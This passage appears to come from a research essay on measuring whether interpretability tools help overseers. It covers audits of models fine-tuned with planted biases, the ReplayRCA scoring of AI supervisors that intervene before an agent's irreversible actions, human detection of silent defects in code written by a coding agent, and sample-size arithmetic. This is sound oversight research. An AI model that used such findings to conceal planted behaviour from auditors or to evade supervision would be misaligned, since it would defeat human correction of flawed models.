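The choice of flawed models also affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that mentioned their planted bias in their reasoning (the two rates had a correlation of 0.79). Using only such models would leave a white-box tool little to add, but excluding them might exaggerate the tool's value.

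The study also needs models without flaws, so that the team can count false alarms. The team should fine-tune these models on harmless data, using the same method as for the flawed ones, so that auditors cannot recognise a flawed model just from the side effects of extra training.

### Score decisions by their consequences

Let π be the share of models that are flawed in practice and L the loss from releasing one, with a loss of 1 for withholding a sound model. Let Δt be the tool's effect on the share of flawed models that auditors withhold, Δf its effect on the share of sound models they withhold, and k its cost per audit. The tool's net value per model is

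π L Δt − (1 − π) Δf − k

Suppose the tool raises the share of flawed models withheld from 60% to 75%, and the share of sound models withheld from 10% to 20%. If 10% of models are flawed and L is 20, the gain is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. If using the tool takes staff time and computing worth 0.05, its net value is 0.16. If only 1% of models are flawed, the same effects give 0.03 − 0.099 = −0.069, so the tool does harm even before subtracting staff time and computing. A study that tested only flawed models would show the same 15-point improvement in both cases.

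The formula uses the real share of flawed models, which is probably much lower than the share in the study. Auditors who know that half the models in the study are flawed will be more suspicious than they would be at work. The team can roughly correct the auditors' credences for this, the same way it would correct the scores of a probe trained on too large a share of harmful conversations.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of scoring for AI supervisors that watch another AI agent handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it with another. The supervisor can intervene only once per run, without being told whether the run is heading for failure.

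The researchers then restore the shop to its state before the intervention, carry out the supervisor's action, and let the agent finish on its own five times. As a control, they do the same with the agent's original action, because supervisors would otherwise get credit for recoveries the agent would have made anyway. The supervisor's score is the success rate with their action minus the rate with the original action, minus 5 percentage points for intervening. The final score, which Canale and Soulis call net damage prevented, is the average over 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The last column below shows the estimated final score if only 5% of runs were heading for failure and needless interventions had no effect beyond the 5-point deduction.

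| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms on 25 good runs | Net damage prevented | Estimate if 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 | 0.7 |

Canale and Soulis tried deductions from 0 to 20 points and got the same order every time. Changing the share of failing runs alters the order, because GPT-6 Luna's false alarms then lose slightly more points than its interventions save. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 25 good runs. A study meant to inform real supervision would need many more.

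The supervisors had no interpretability tools, but a team could test one with the same design by giving some supervisors a probe's score before each irreversible action.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Utility shows whether a tool helped but not how. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured oversight in three ways while 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people said they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

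Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail; and in two, it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants fixed the defect in 28 and missed it or failed to fix it in 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers who asked auditors only whether a tool made them more confident would therefore learn little about whether it worked.

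The amount of checking was also not a reliable guide to whether participants fixed the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the supplied checks. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two other defects without such a targeted check.

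An audit study can record the same steps to find out where a tool helps. SAE labels might lead more auditors to examine the right risk, as they did for the anti-regulation model in AuditBench, without helping them interpret what they find.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not fix. Longer checking may have helped them find defects, or finding a defect may have given them more to do. Either way, a team that let only one group work longer could not separate the tool's effect from the effect of the extra time.

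Dissanayake and colleagues' measure of effective oversight is incomplete for a study of decision value because it covers only planted defects and doesn't count needless changes to correct code against participants.

### How many audits a study needs

Suppose auditors without the tool find the flaw in 35% of flawed models, about the rate that AuditBench's investigator achieved with chat alone, and the team wants to detect a rise to 45%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

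n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 370

independent audits. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a rise to 40% instead would take about 1,470 per group.

This covers only detection. In the earlier example, detecting the gain of 0.21 per model with the same reliability would take about 340 audits of flawed models and 340 of sound ones in each group.

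Repeated audits of one model are not independent, because a flaw that one auditor finds easily will probably be easy for the next. If a team audited a single model 370 times in each group, it would learn the tool's effect on that model and almost nothing about others. When the two groups audit different models, m times each, the required number of audits grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same model. With ten audits per model and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 1,370 audits spread over 137 models.

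The team can give both groups the same models, so that neither group gets harder ones. But a tool may still help on some models and hurt on others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, the team needs at least 32 models to detect an average rise of 10 points, no matter how many times it audits each one.

AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. Petri's summaries raised the success rate by about 38 points on one behaviour and lowered it by about 36 on another, so results on models that share a behaviour are probably far from independent. If the tool's effect depends mainly on the behaviour, the effective sample size is about 14. A study could then reliably detect an average rise of 10 points only if the effect's standard deviation across behaviours was below about 13 points.

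Canale and Soulis estimate that about 84 failures would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in how well two of the better models diagnose failures. This comparison requires fewer failures because both models diagnose the same ones, and because each score averages five attempts instead of recording a single success or failure.

Audits by the same person are also correlated. When Dissanayake and colleagues compared the two rounds of their study, they allowed for this by clustering the standard errors by participant. They also adjusted for the task, which mattered because participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and only 8% in another.

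### When AI agents can stand in for human overseers

At one working day per audit, 740 human audits would take about three years of working time. AI auditors would take much less. If the real overseer will be an AI agent, the study can measure that agent's decisions directly. If people will make the decisions, the team needs evidence that the AI auditor responds to the tool as people would.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models. In the largest comparison it describes, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An AI-only study could therefore easily report a benefit that human auditors would not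 get.

An AI agent that usually agrees with people can still give a badly biased estimate if its errors differ between the conditions the study compares. This is likely with interpretability tools, because an agent may be able to use output that would overwhelm a person, and a tool may help people even if it adds nothing for an agent that reads transcripts well.

AI agents are safer for planning a human study than for replacing its participants. Piloting the study with agents can reveal ambiguous instructions or a task that is too easy. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses language models to refine experiments before people take part. It also describes earlier work in which the same instructions produced significantly different response patterns in different models, so a pilot with a single model may mislead.

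A team can also combine the two kinds of data. People carry out some audits, an AI agent repeats them, and the agent then audits many more models drawn from the same population. Within each group, the team estimates people's success rate as

Y − λ(F − F′)

Here Y is people's success rate, F is the agent's rate on the same models, and F′ is its rate on the extra models. The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time, while the agent succeeds 60% of the time on the same models and 56% on the extra ones. The models people audited were apparently a little easier than average, so with a λ of 0.5 the estimate for people falls to 38%. Even if the agent is much better or worse than people, this doesn't bias the result in large samples.

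The savings so far are small. In one study that Hullman, Broska and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, or about 13%. At that rate, a study would still need about 330 human audits per group, instead of 370.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Even a study with human auditors and planted flaws is a proxy for a real release decision. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued in December 2025 that researchers should make more use of proxy tasks that have an objective score and a clear link to a safety goal. Researchers often use a technical measure instead, such as how accurately an SAE reproduces activations. Nobody knows how accurate an SAE must be before it helps an overseer, so researchers can keep improving its accuracy for years without learning whether the tool is useful.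 A proxy task can give an answer in weeks, whereas real release decisions are rare and their outcomes may stay unknown.

One objection to using a proxy is that it can stop reflecting the decision it represents, especially once researchers optimise for it. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (2025) argues that results can fail to carry over when the decision problem changes, even without such optimisation. In ReplayRCA, for example, Canale and Soulis showed GPT-6.1 Sol the same 62 failing runs after they had ended and told it that the runs had failed. Its corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 points. As a live supervisor, it raised the rate by only 30.6 points and came last. A team that used diagnosis after the fact as a proxy for live supervision would have overrated GPT-6.1 Sol, although the other three supervisors tested both ways showed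 no significant gap.

The DeepMind team accepts this danger and advises researchers to keep questioning their proxies and replace those that stop tracking the goal. One way to detect this is to test several tools periodically with both the proxy task and a full decision study. If the tools that do best on the task no longer lead to the best decisions, researchers should change the task.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that researchers end up valuing only work that improves a metric and stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. It adds that interpretability research requires extra work to access a model's internals, yet is compared with black-box methods that don't need that access.

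That comparison is fair for an overseer choosing a tool, because the overseer could spend the extra money on black-box testing instead. The objection is stronger when a funder is choosing what to research, because a study of today's decisions doesn't measure the value of knowledge that might lead to a better tool later.
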